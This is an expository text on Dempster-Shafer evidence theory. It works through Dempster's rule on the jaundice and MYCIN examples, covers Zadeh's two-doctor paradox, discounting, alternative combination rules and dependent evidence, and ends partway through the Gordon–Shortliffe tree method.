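Bayesian conditioning is a special case of Dempster's rule. In the jaundice example, we can treat the five priors (0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10) as masses on singletons and combine them with evidence that puts a mass of 1 on {G, P}. The three liver causes conflict with this evidence, so κ is their total mass, 0.7. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.3 gives gallstones 0.67 and pancreatic cancer 0.33, the same result as Bayes' theorem.

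The car example shows why a mass of 0.9 on a pair differs from 0.45 on each member. If a second sensor establishes for certain that the object is not a vehicle, all of the 0.9 moves to {pedestrian}. If the first report had instead put 0.45 on each, the vehicle's 0.45 would conflict with the second sensor's report, and rescaling would give the pedestrian 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82.

### Three observations of one patient

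Gordon and Shortliffe work through the four-cause version with three observations. The first supports a cause inside the liver to the degree 0.6 and does not distinguish between hepatitis and cirrhosis. The second counts against hepatitis to the degree 0.7, so it supports {C, G, P}. In both cases the rest of the mass stays on Θ. In the table, each cell holds the intersection of its row and column and the product of their masses:

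| | {C, G, P}: 0.7 | Θ: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{H, C}: 0.6** | {C}: 0.42 | {H, C}: 0.18 |
| **Θ: 0.4** | {C, G, P}: 0.28 | Θ: 0.12 |

No intersection is empty, so κ is 0 and the products are the new masses. Cirrhosis has a mass of 0.42 because it is the only cause that fits both observations, although neither observation was specifically about it.

The third observation supports hepatitis to the degree 0.8:

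| | {C}: 0.42 | {H, C}: 0.18 | {C, G, P}: 0.28 | Θ: 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{H}: 0.8** | empty: 0.336 | {H}: 0.144 | empty: 0.224 | {H}: 0.096 |
| **Θ: 0.2** | {C}: 0.084 | {H, C}: 0.036 | {C, G, P}: 0.056 | Θ: 0.024 |

Here κ = 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56. Hepatitis gets (0.144 + 0.096) / 0.44 = 0.545. The other masses are 0.191 for {C}, 0.082 for {H, C}, 0.127 for {C, G, P} and 0.055 for Θ. The belief intervals develop as follows:

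| Hypothesis | After the first observation | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.545 to 0.682 |
| Cirrhosis | 0 to 1 | 0.42 to 1 | 0.191 to 0.455 |
| Gallstones | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.182 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.182 |
| Inside the liver {H, C} | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.818 to 1 |
| Outside the liver {G, P} | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.182 |

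The support for hepatitis raises belief in the liver group from 0.60 to 0.818 and lowers the plausibility of gallstones, without the extra rules that MYCIN needed for such effects.

Support does not pass down the tree in the same way. The two conflicting tests for hepatitis gave it a belief of 0.545 and a plausibility of 0.682, and the evidence about the liver changes neither value. That evidence reduces only the plausibility of the causes outside the liver. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence that favors both liver causes equally would also have raised the probability of hepatitis, but Dempster's rule leaves that support on the pair until other evidence distinguishes the two diseases.

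### Why the interval is not a range of probabilities

An interval such as 0.545 to 0.682 for hepatitis can be read consistently as bounds on its true probability if it comes from a single mass assignment, because it then contains exactly the probabilities one could get by dividing each mass among the members of its set. This reading fails once Dempster's rule has combined several assignments.

The jaundice example shows this. If beliefs are read as bounds on probability, the first observation puts the probability of hepatitis or cirrhosis at 0.6 or more, and the second puts the probability of hepatitis at 0.3 or less. Cirrhosis must therefore have a probability of at least 0.3, but Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 0.42. The higher figure comes from the rule's assumption that the two observations are distinct. This reading fails when the third observation is added, because the probability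 of hepatitis would have to be both at least 0.8 and at most 0.3.

Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning*, which first appeared in the 1980s, found the same effect with a die. Over many throws, one sensor records that half the results are odd and half even. Over a separate set of throws, another records that half are small (1 to 3) and half large (4 to 6). Given these proportions, a 2 could come up anywhere from never to half the time. Dempster's rule assigns 0.25 each to {2}, {5}, {1, 3} and {4, 6}, so the belief interval for a 2 narrows to the single value 0.25. Fung and Chong objected that ignorance should have remained. They attributed the result to both sensors having observed the same die, which makes the evidence less distinct than the rule requires.

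Shafer had already rejected the interpretation of beliefs as bounds on probability in 1981. Others developed a theory of upper and lower bounds, but he regarded it as a different theory with a different scale. In his theory, a belief of 0.545 measures how far the evidence goes towards proving hepatitis.

### MYCIN's rules as mass assignments

Gordon and Shortliffe proposed keeping MYCIN's rules and certainty factors (CFs) and replacing only the combining function. All the triples with the same object and attribute, such as the possible identities of ORGANISM-1, would form one frame. A rule that supports *Pseudomonas* with a CF of 0.4 becomes a mass of 0.4 on {*Pseudomonas*} and 0.6 on Θ. A rule with a CF of -0.8 becomes a mass of 0.8 on the set of all other organisms and 0.2 on Θ, which avoids negative numbers.

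The conversion assumes that a CF measures the same thing as a mass. But the experts were not told the definition of a mass when they gave their numbers, and they had not been asked for likelihood ratios either.

A frame must also contain exactly one true answer. Barnett had doubted that MYCIN met this condition, since a patient can have several infections at once. Gordon and Shortliffe replied that MYCIN treats each organism as a separate object, so each has its own frame and only one identity. A few attributes, such as a patient's allergies, can have several true values, but physicians usually know these for certain and the program seldom has to combine evidence about them.

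INTERNIST-1 would have been harder to convert because its patients could have any combination of about 600 diseases, by Gordon and Shortliffe's count. A frame that listed every combination would have 2⁶⁰⁰ members, so they suggested using the program's own groups of competing diseases as separate frames.

Shafer stresses that a frame must be detailed enough to express what the evidence indicates. If the clues to a burglary suggest an inside job, the frame has to distinguish insiders from outsiders. A frame of organism identities is detailed enough for evidence about MYCIN's families of bacteria, because each family is a set of identities. With this frame, the program would not need separate attributes for Class and Identity, and it could no longer favor both one family and an organism from another without registering a conflict.

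### Rules that agree and rules that disagree

Two rules that support *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 and 0.7 do not conflict. Three of the four products go to {*Pseudomonas*}, 0.28 + 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.82, and 0.18 stays on Θ. MYCIN's formula gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82, and the two methods agree whenever both rules favor the same conclusion or both oppose it. Dempster's rule therefore also turns many weak rules that agree into near certainty. Barnett traces MYCIN's formula to Jakob Bernoulli's work of about 1713, and Shafer finds it earlier, in George Hooper's 1699 article on the credibility of witnesses.

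The results differ when one rule supports *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 and another opposes it at 0.8. Under Dempster's rule, the conflict is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The belief in *Pseudomonas* is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.68 = 0.118, the belief against it is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.68 = 0.706, and 0.176 is uncommitted, so the belief interval for *Pseudomonas* is 0.118 to 0.294. Van Melle's revised formula gives a CF of (0.4 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.4) = −0.667, which amounts to a belief of 0.667 against *Pseudomonas* and none in favor. With conflicting evidence, this formula always leaves no belief on the weaker side and less on the stronger side than Dempster's rule does.

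| Evidence for | Evidence against | Revised CF | Belief for | Belief against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | -0.667 | 0.118 | 0.706 | 0.176 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The last row shows the case that prompted van Melle's revision, in which many rules are favorable and one is contrary. The two calculi give almost the same result there.

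The first four rows all have a CF of 0, although they describe very different patients. If rules of equal strength s support and oppose a hypothesis, κ is s² and each side keeps

s(1 − s) / (1 − s²) = s / (1 + s)

so stronger evidence leaves more belief on both sides and less on Θ. A CF is a single number that measures the balance between the two sides, and a balance of 0 is the same whether both sides are empty or both are heavy. The separate totals in the 1975 version of MYCIN did hold the missing information, but the program never used it.

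Gordon and Shortliffe thought it obvious that strong evidence on both sides should be distinguished from no evidence. They are right when the physician is choosing what to do next, because two strong findings that contradict each other suggest that one is wrong and worth repeating, while a patient about whom nothing is known needs a first test. The CF is easier to defend as a guide to which organism is likely, because likelihood ratios of 10 and 1/10 also cancel exactly under Bayes' theorem and return the hypothesis to its prior probability.

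### Rules about rival organisms

The choice of calculus matters most for rival organisms, because MYCIN connected their CFs only when one of them was certain. Suppose one rule supports *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 and another supports streptococcus at 0.7. MYCIN would keep both numbers, which add up to 1.1. With belief functions, beliefs in rival organisms can never add up to more than 1. Under Dempster's rule the two conclusions conflict, with κ = 0.28, so *Pseudomonas* falls to 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.72 = 0.167 and streptococcus to 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.583. The remaining 0.25 stays on Θ.

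The same calculation corrects the list of identities that MYCIN printed. Its first three CFs were 0.74 for *E. coli*, 0.70 for *Bacteroides* and 0.40 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Treated as separate pieces of support, they combine to beliefs of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.10, with 0.15 uncommitted. The order is unchanged, and conflict made up 0.68 of the total before normalization.

Gordon and Shortliffe also combine the 0.4 for *Pseudomonas* with a rule that opposes streptococcus at 0.7. The two pieces of evidence do not conflict, because *Pseudomonas* is one of the organisms that are not streptococcus. Support for *Pseudomonas* therefore counts toward "not streptococcus", which raises belief in it from 0.7 to 0.82. Belief in *Pseudomonas* stays at 0.4, because evidence against streptococcus does not favor *Pseudomonas* over the other remaining organisms.

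With enough evidence against its rivals, however, an organism gains belief by elimination. In a longer example, Gordon and Shortliffe assume that the infection must be *Pseudomonas*, staphylococcus or streptococcus, and that eight rules have succeeded. The table pools the rules for and against each organism and compares the revised CF with the belief interval:

| Organism | Pooled support | Pooled opposition | Revised CF | Belief interval |
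|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudomonas* | 0.30 | 0.84 | -0.77 | 0.023 to 0.078 |
| Staphylococcus | 0.70 | 0.80 | -0.33 | 0.160 to 0.229 |
| Streptococcus | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.704 to 0.816 |

Both methods rank streptococcus first. Under Dempster's rule, belief in streptococcus exceeds the 0.58 from the rules about that organism, because the evidence against the other two leaves it as the only candidate. Dempster's rule also keeps some belief in staphylococcus, which MYCIN would no longer treat as a possibility.

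Elimination depends on which organisms the frame includes. If a fourth organism is possible and no rule mentions it, the evidence against *Pseudomonas* and staphylococcus no longer singles out streptococcus. With the same rules and numbers, belief in streptococcus falls from 0.70 to 0.47, and the unmentioned organism has a plausibility of 0.34. MYCIN's certainty factors would not have changed, since they do not depend on the list of candidates.

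All eight rules concern single organisms. Barnett proved that evidence of this kind can be combined in time proportional to the size of the frame. The result does not cover a rule about a whole family of bacteria, and the general calculation can take exponentially longer.

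## Conflicting and shared evidence under Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are reliable and that their evidence is separate. Sources that contradict each other may not all be reliable, and sources that agree may be relying on the same evidence. The rule multiplies their belief masses and rescales the result in both cases, and most objections to it start from one of these situations.

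### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh questioned Dempster's rule in a 1979 memorandum, and an example of his became the standard objection. In the version given in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumor. Both assign a mass of 0.01 to a tumor, but one assigns 0.99 to meningitis and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion.

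| | {concussion}: 0.99 | {tumor}: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **{meningitis}: 0.99** | empty: 0.9801 | empty: 0.0099 |
| **{tumor}: 0.01** | empty: 0.0099 | {tumor}: 0.0001 |

The conflict κ is 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all on the tumor, and rescaling turns it into 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1. The combined belief that the patient has a tumor is therefore 1, even though both doctors thought a tumor very improbable.

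Bayes' theorem gives the same result with these numbers if both doctors started from equal probabilities for the three conditions and used findings that are independent given each condition. Multiplying their probabilities term by term gives 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for a tumor, so after normalization the tumor has probability 1. Each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. If each doctor really could exclude the other's diagnosis, the tumor would be the right answer.

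Few doctors mean exactly zero, however. Raising each zero to 0.0001, and lowering each doctor's leading diagnosis by the same amount, reduces the combined probability of a tumor from 1 to 0.34. Raising each zero to 0.001 reduces it to 0.05. The paradox therefore depends on a difference in the input that is too small for any physician to judge.

Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, defends the rule by arguing, in effect, that anyone who accepts its assumptions must accept the diagnosis of a tumor, because each expert has ruled out the other's preferred diagnosis. But Pichon also takes a conflict of 0.9999 as a sign that the assumptions may be wrong, so even a defender of the rule would not act on the result. Part of Zadeh's objection still holds, because a program that does not report κ separately gives its user no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

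### Discounting

The oldest repair, which Shafer included in his 1976 book, discounts the reports of unreliable sources before combining them with Dempster's rule. If a source is unreliable with probability α, the method multiplies every mass the source assigns by 1 − α and adds the remaining α to Θ. Pichon (2024), in *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence*, compares an unreliable source to a broken watch, which may show the right time but gives no reason to believe it.

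If each doctor is 90% reliable, the first report becomes 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumor and 0.1 on Θ, and the second changes in the same way. Dempster's rule then gives 0.0891 / 0.190 = 0.47 to meningitis, the same to concussion, 0.01 to the tumor and 0.05 to Θ. Most physicians would find this sensible. The result hardly depends on the exact reliability. The tumor gets 0.015 if each doctor is 99% reliable and 0.057 if each is 99.9% reliable.

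Discounting requires somebody to supply the reliabilities, and it also weakens reports that agree. Two independent reports that each support hepatitis at 0.6 combine to 0.84, but only to 0.79 if the program first discounts each to 90% of its value. If the reliabilities are fixed in advance, the order of the reports still does not matter. Work continues on schemes that calculate the weights instead, such as the one in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026). When the weights depend on how much the reports conflict, each new report can change all the earlier weights, so the program has to keep the original reports and recombine them.

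### Moving the conflict elsewhere

Other repairs leave the reports alone and change what happens to the 0.9999.

Philippe Smets dropped the rescaling and left the conflicting mass on the empty set. A large mass there can mean that the true answer is missing from the frame. Ronald Yager moved the conflicting mass to Θ, the whole frame, which treats contradictory reports as no information. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, so that conflict between evidence for meningitis and evidence for concussion supports "meningitis or concussion". One can also average the two mass assignments.

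| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumor | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Dempster, each doctor discounted to 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on Θ |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on Θ |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 on each other pair |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |

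Dubois and Prade's rule gives perhaps the closest result to what a third doctor would conclude from the two reports. Its drawback is that the unions to which it assigns mass may not be in the hypothesis tree. A conflict between hepatitis and gallstones, for example, would put mass on the pair, which has no clinical name.

Smets's version, which omits rescaling, can lower belief in an event even when experts agree. Klopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, takes two independent experts who both give an event 0.7 and its negation 0.3. Smets's version gives the event 0.49 and its negation 0.09, while Dempster's rule gives the event 0.84. With ten such experts, Smets's version would give the event less than 0.03 and the empty set 0.97.

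Wilson (2013), in the 1993 paper *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, objects that the empty set is unnecessary even when the frame may be incomplete, because one can add a member meaning "none of the others". If each doctor's "meningitis", "concussion" or "tumor" also allows for this fourth possibility, the reports no longer conflict, and Dempster's own rule puts 0.9999 on "none of the others". This is hardly better than certainty of a tumor, since both doctors were sure that the patient had one of the three conditions.

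The repairs also differ in whether the order of the evidence matters. Gordon and Shortliffe considered order-independence an important property, because a physician's findings arrive in no particular sequence. Suppose two reports support a hypothesis at 0.8 and one opposes it at 0.8, the case that caused trouble for a running certainty factor in MYCIN:

| Method | Belief if the opposing report comes last | Belief if it comes second |
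|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Smets | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Yager; Dubois and Prade | 0.19 | 0.70 |

Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's give the same result on a yes-or-no question. If the opposing report comes second, it cancels most of the first report and the conflict becomes ignorance, which the third report then converts to belief. A program can avoid this by combining all the reports without rescaling and moving the conflict to ignorance only at the end. The answer is then 0.19 whatever the order of the reports, but one contrary report can keep belief low, as it did under MYCIN's 1975 formula.

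Yager's rule has recently been used for an unrelated reason, numerical stability. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) builds the combination of evidence into a neural network that learns from gradients, the rates at which its output changes with its inputs. Dividing by 1 − κ makes these gradients grow without bound as κ approaches 1. Programmers can keep 1 − κ above some minimum, but according to the paper this safeguard has no meaning in the theory and suppresses the high-conflict cases it ought to handle. Yager's rule avoids the problem because it does not divide by 1 − κ. This is a good argument about numerical stability, but it has no bearing on which belief a physician should hold.

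### Is κ a reliable warning?

κ is a poor measure of disagreement, although a common piece of advice is to use Dempster's rule only when κ is low. Klopotek's two experts hold identical opinions, yet their κ is 0.42. In Gordon and Shortliffe's example with three observations, κ was 0.56 and the result was reasonable.

Dempster's rule can also give odd results that have little to do with the amount of conflict. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a case in which one of two equally reliable doctors has no influence on the combined diagnosis. This can happen in the jaundice example. Suppose one doctor puts 0.6 on hepatitis and 0.4 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, and the other puts 0.3 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, 0.5 on gallstones and 0.2 on Θ. Hepatitis gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the pair gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and κ is 0.5. Rescaling then restores the first doctor's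 original values of 0.6 and 0.4. The same would happen with any κ below 1.

The paper concludes that high conflict cannot be the whole problem. The zeros again seem to be responsible, because the first doctor left no mass on Θ and so ruled out every diagnosis outside the liver. If that doctor is instead taken to be 90% reliable, gallstones get a belief of 0.09 and the second report affects the result.

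Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) propose a stricter test in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, an abstract from 1986. They picture a table with one row per individual and one column per source, where each entry is the set of values that the source allows. Two sources are combinable only if some table exists in which the two entries in every row share a member. Zadeh's doctors fail this test because the 99% of rows that one doctor marks "meningitis" would have no matching entry in the other doctor's column.

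The test also rules out combining a rule that supports *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 with one that opposes it at 0.8, because the 40% of rows that support it would have to be matched with rows from the 20% that the other rule leaves open. Any two different probability distributions fail too, since every row would need the same single value in both columns, so the test would forbid most Bayesian updating. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013), a reply from 1987, uses a model in which each mass is conditional on its own evidence. In that model, the proportions among patients with one finding need not match those among patients with another, so the test places no limit on Dempster's rule.

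Researchers still raise the objection. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls the rule's result dictatorial and proposes possibility theory instead, which rates how possible and how necessary each hypothesis is. The tumor keeps a value of 0.01, but the method assesses the hypotheses from each doctor's report separately, so it avoids the paradox partly by not merging the reports. By contrast, Pichon shows that several of the alternatives follow from explicit assumptions about the sources. Dempster's rule is correct if both sources are reliable, and averaging is correct if exactly one is and nobody knows which. If at least one is reliable, the correct method is the disjunctive rule, which assigns every product to the union of the two sets. Tammet and colleagues likewise match each formula to the situation in which it is correct. Neither approach determines which situation applies, but each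 shows what a physician assumes by choosing a formula.

### Distinct bodies of evidence

Contradictory reports produce a nonzero κ, but when one report merely repeats another, κ is 0 and the program has no sign of a problem. Two reports that each support hepatitis at 0.6 combine to 0.84 even if the second only copies the first. Certainty factors double count shared evidence in the same way.

Shafer's 1976 book excluded shared evidence by requiring "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". In 1978 he explained that one should break the evidence into simple items, such as a neighbor's testimony, that depend on intuitively independent "small worlds of experience". Many readers wanted a firmer criterion. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has formal methods for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that a Bayesian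 has to make the same intuitive judgment before using those methods.

Shafer is right that no formula can show whether two findings share a source. But a Bayesian who knows that they do can specify the probability of the second finding given the first, and Dempster's rule has no term for that probability.

Judging independence is harder still for the author of a rule-based program, who writes rules one at a time and does not know which of them will succeed together in a given patient. Two rules may have different premises that both rest on the same blood sample, or on answers from the same tired physician. MYCIN's 500 rules form almost 125,000 pairs, and although most pairs never bear on the same question, nobody could have checked the rest for every kind of patient. Even a single pair can be difficult to judge. Wilson notes that Shafer's standard of comparison, messages in independently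 chosen random codes, is often so unlike the actual evidence that it is hard to say whether the comparison holds.

When the shared source is known, one can often reorganize the evidence. Suppose two laboratory tests on one blood sample each support *E. coli* at 0.6, because the sample is good with a probability of 0.75 and each test works with a probability of 0.8. The sample and the two tests are three separate uncertainties. The evidence supports *E. coli* if the sample is good and at least one test works:

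0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72

This lies between the 0.6 for a repetition and the 0.84 for separate evidence. Shafer described this way of sorting dependent evidence into independent items in a paper he submitted in 1984 to the main American conference on artificial intelligence. The conference rejected the paper, which did not appear until 2016.

### Rules for dependent sources

If nobody knows how the sources overlap, a program can use an idempotent rule, under which combining a report with itself changes nothing. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) argues that any rule for dependent sources must have this property. Averaging has it, and so does the cautious rule. For two reports in favor of the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies the masses they leave uncommitted, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. Under the cautious rule, two reports of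 0.6 therefore give 0.6, and reports of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.7. The cautious rule also gives the same result in any order, which makes it more convenient than pairwise averaging.

The cautious rule protects against shared evidence less than its name suggests, because it compares remainders only for the same set. If one report supports {hepatitis, cirrhosis} at 0.6 and another supports {cirrhosis, gallstones, pancreatic cancer} at 0.7, the cautious rule gives cirrhosis 0.42, exactly as Dempster's rule does. But if the reports share a source and fail together as often as possible, both are right with probability 0.6, so cirrhosis should get 0.6. The rule also needs some mass on Θ in every report, so it cannot combine the reports of Zadeh's doctors.

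The other drawback is that the cautious rule loses information when the evidence is separate. Ten independent reports of 0.6 stay at 0.6, although together they should reach 0.9999. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates this kind of loss exactly. Counting a shared source once is correct if its reports depend on one another completely, but it loses more information the weaker the dependence. A new report from the same source still adds some evidence, as the second test on the blood sample does. In the paper's experiments, the language models Opus and Sol changed their estimates by the correct amount for such a report.

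*Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) classifies four rules by whether the sources are distinct and whether all or only some of them are reliable. This omits partly overlapping sources, which are probably the usual case in medicine. Pichon handles them by specifying the covariance between the sources' failures. The two tests on one sample both fail to support *E. coli* with probability 0.28, compared with 0.16 if they were independent, so the covariance is 0.12 and the method again gives 0.72. When the covariance is 0, the method is the same as Dempster's rule.

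Here too, an exact calculation needs many numbers. Numbers for pairs of sources are not enough, because three sources can depend on one another in ways that no pair shows, so n sources need 2ⁿ − n − 1 numbers, one for each group of two or more. Ten rules about one organism would need 1,013, many more than any expert could estimate.

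## The Gordon–Shortliffe method for a tree of hypotheses

Dempster's rule takes a lot of computation even when all the evidence is independent. A frame with n candidates has 2ⁿ subsets, and any of them may hold mass. To combine two general mass assignments, a program multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other, which can take 4ⁿ products. That is about a thousand products for the five causes of jaundice, a million for ten candidates and a trillion for twenty.

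Belief in a set is also a sum over all its subsets, so computing it can take exponential time even after the evidence has been combined. Barnett admitted in a footnote that he had not proved exponential time to be unavoidable, only that a program needs it if it follows the formulas directly. A data structure described in *Complexity of Hierarchical Trees in Evidence Theory* helps only a little, reducing the worst case from the order of 4ⁿ steps to a quarter of that.

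Cleckner (1985), in *Tactical Evidential Reasoning*, found long discussions of the full rule's computational demands but no published timings. Cleckner, a U.S. Army captain, wrote a Pascal program that used the full rule to help intelligence analysts infer what an enemy intended. On a computer with 320 kilobytes of memory, the program could handle at most nine candidates, and calculating the beliefs for nine took about 100 seconds.

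INTERNIST-1's diseases could be combined in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways, a number with 181 digits. A frame made up of these combinations would have 2 raised to that number of subsets, far more than any computer could handle. Gordon and Shortliffe called this "harrowing", but added that the evidence about one patient might concern only a few of the subsets.

### Barnett's shortcut for single candidates

Barnett's 1981 method avoids the cost by restricting the evidence. Each piece must support one candidate or oppose one candidate, as most of MYCIN's rules did. The program first pools the support for each candidate into a total f and the opposition into a total a, using MYCIN's formula for rules that agree. It then combines the two totals by Dempster's rule, which leaves three masses:

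p = f(1 − a) / (1 − fa), on the candidate

c = a(1 − f) / (1 − fa), on all the other candidates together

r = (1 − f)(1 − a) / (1 − fa), on Θ

The last step combines the candidates with one another. It is short because only two kinds of combination leave a set that is not empty. Either exactly one candidate has direct support and nothing supports its rivals, or no candidate has direct support and the evidence has not excluded all of them. With d = c + r, the belief in candidate i is

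Bel({i}) = K × (pᵢ × the product of the other candidates' d + rᵢ × the product of the other candidates' c)

The first product covers direct support for i, and the second covers elimination, when the evidence excludes every rival. The factor K rescales the masses:

1/K = the sum over all i of (pᵢ × the product of the other candidates' d) + the product of all the d − the product of all the c

Suppose the evidence supports hepatitis at 0.8, opposes it at 0.7 and supports gallstones at 0.6. For hepatitis, p = 0.545, c = 0.318 and r = 0.136, so d = 0.455. For gallstones, p = 0.6, c = 0 and d = 0.4. There is no evidence for or against the other three causes, so each has p = 0, c = 0 and d = 1. Then 1/K = 0.545 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.455 + 0.455 × 0.4 = 0.673. Belief in hepatitis is 0.218 / 0.673 = 0.32, and belief in gallstones is 0.273 / 0.673 = 0.41.

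The program keeps a few numbers for each candidate, so its running time grows in proportion to n. On Cleckner's computer, Barnett's method had room for 1,000 candidates. It is also easy to update when reports change. In Barnett's example of a program that monitors sensors, a revised reading changes only one candidate's totals. He warned that such programs should check for support of exactly 1, because a single certain report suppresses most of the other evidence, and the rule gives no result when two certain reports favor different candidates.

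The formulas can give the belief in any group of candidates, but they cannot accept evidence about a group. They therefore cannot use the scan that shows widened bile ducts, which supports {G, P} without distinguishing its members. For larger problems, Barnett suggested dividing the candidates in several independent ways. To choose music for a dinner guest, for example, one can ask separately about style, vocal or instrumental music, and favorite instruments. Each question has its own small frame. Similarly, "inside or outside the liver" could be a frame with two members. Barnett left the efficient pooling of evidence across such frames to a second paper.

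### Restricting the evidence to a tree

Gordon and Shortliffe ended their 1984 chapter on MYCIN with this problem. They thought that changing the theory or placing a reasonable restriction on the evidence could make the calculation practical. Their 1985 method does both.

In the Gordon–Shortliffe method, a rule can support or oppose only the sets of candidates that experts name as important in their field. These sets must form a tree in which each has only one parent. The jaundice tree has eight sets. A tree over n candidates has at most 2n − 1 sets if every set that divides has at least two parts, so 20 organisms need at most 39 sets instead of more than a million.

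The method lets experts write rules at whatever level of the hierarchy suits their knowledge. If a finding suggests the Enterobacteriaceae, a rule can support that family directly, whereas MYCIN's experts sometimes had to list its members and guess a certainty factor (CF) for each.

A tree does not suit every field, however, and it fits even bacteria imperfectly. Gordon and Shortliffe's 1984 chapter introduces the theory with a stain that narrows the candidates to gram-negative organisms, followed by evidence about their shape. The gram-negative organisms and the rods overlap, but neither set contains the other, because some gram-negative organisms are spheres and some rods are gram-positive. A tree that divides the organisms by stain and then by shape has one set for gram-negative rods and another for gram-positive rods, but none for rods in general. It therefore has no set that matches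 evidence that an organism is a rod when its stain is unknown.

Cleckner faced the same problem. An analyst who expects an attack in one of three sectors may care about both "sector 1 or 2" and "sector 2 or 3", which would give sector 2 two parents.

### Combining the confirming evidence

The calculation has three stages. The first is Barnett's pooling, applied to every set in the tree below Θ. If rules support a set X with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, their total is

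s(X) = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The program pools the evidence against X in the same way into a second total, t(X).

The second stage combines all the support and ignores the opposition for the moment. It follows Dempster's rule exactly, because any two sets in a tree are either nested or have no member in common. Their intersection is therefore the smaller set or the empty set, and no product can land outside the tree. For each set A in the tree,

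m(A) = K × s(A) × the product of 1 − s(X) over every X in the tree that does not contain A

m(Θ) = K × the product of 1 − s(X) over every X in the tree below Θ

where K again makes the masses add up to 1. Mass ends up on exactly A if the evidence for A is sound and the evidence for everything smaller than A or separate from A is not. Evidence for a larger set that contains A makes no difference, because its intersection with A is A.

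If support is 0.6 for HCO, the causes inside the liver, and 0.8 for hepatitis, then hepatitis gets a mass of 0.8, because the only other supported set contains it. HCO gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and Θ gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. These masses add up to 1, so K is 1. If another rule supported gallstones at 0.5, all three masses would be multiplied by 0.5, and gallstones would get 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. Rescaling would then give hepatitis 0.74, HCO 0.11, and gallstones and Θ 0.07 each.

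The condition on X is easy to get wrong. In a worked example with a tree of enemy intentions such as attack, defend and withdraw, Cleckner omits the factor for a rival set from two of the products.

### Adding the disconfirming evidence

Evidence against a set supports its complement, which is usually not in the tree. For example, evidence against hepatitis supports {C, O, G, P}. Under Dempster's rule, intersecting such complements with the sets in the tree can produce a large share of all the subsets of Θ, which makes the computation exponential again.

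The third stage prevents this with an approximation. The program takes the opposed sets one at a time. For each opposed set X, with total opposition t, it goes through every set A that holds mass:

| Relation of A to X | Example | What happens to the mass on A |
|---|---|---|
| A is X or lies inside X | A = H, X = H | 1 − t of it stays, and the rest is conflict |
| A and X have no member in common | A = G, X = H | All of it stays |
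| A contains X, and the rest of A is in the tree | A = GP, X = G | 1 − t of it stays, and t of it moves to the rest of A, here P |
| A contains X, and the rest of A is not in the tree | A = HCO, X = H | All of it stays, although Dempster's rule would move t of it to {C, O} |

The program then rescales the masses and goes on to the next opposed set. The conflict is t times the current belief in X, so the scale factor is 1 / (1 − t × Bel(X)).

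Only the last row departs from Dempster's rule. When mass belongs on a set outside the tree, the method moves it to the smallest set in the tree that contains that set, which in this situation is always A. With 20 organisms, the second and third stages each take at most about 1,500 multiplications.

Suppose the evidence also opposes hepatitis at 0.7. The table continues the example with 0.6 for HCO and 0.8 for hepatitis:

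| Set | After the confirming evidence | Before rescaling | Gordon–Shortliffe result | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| {C, O} | | | | 0.191 |
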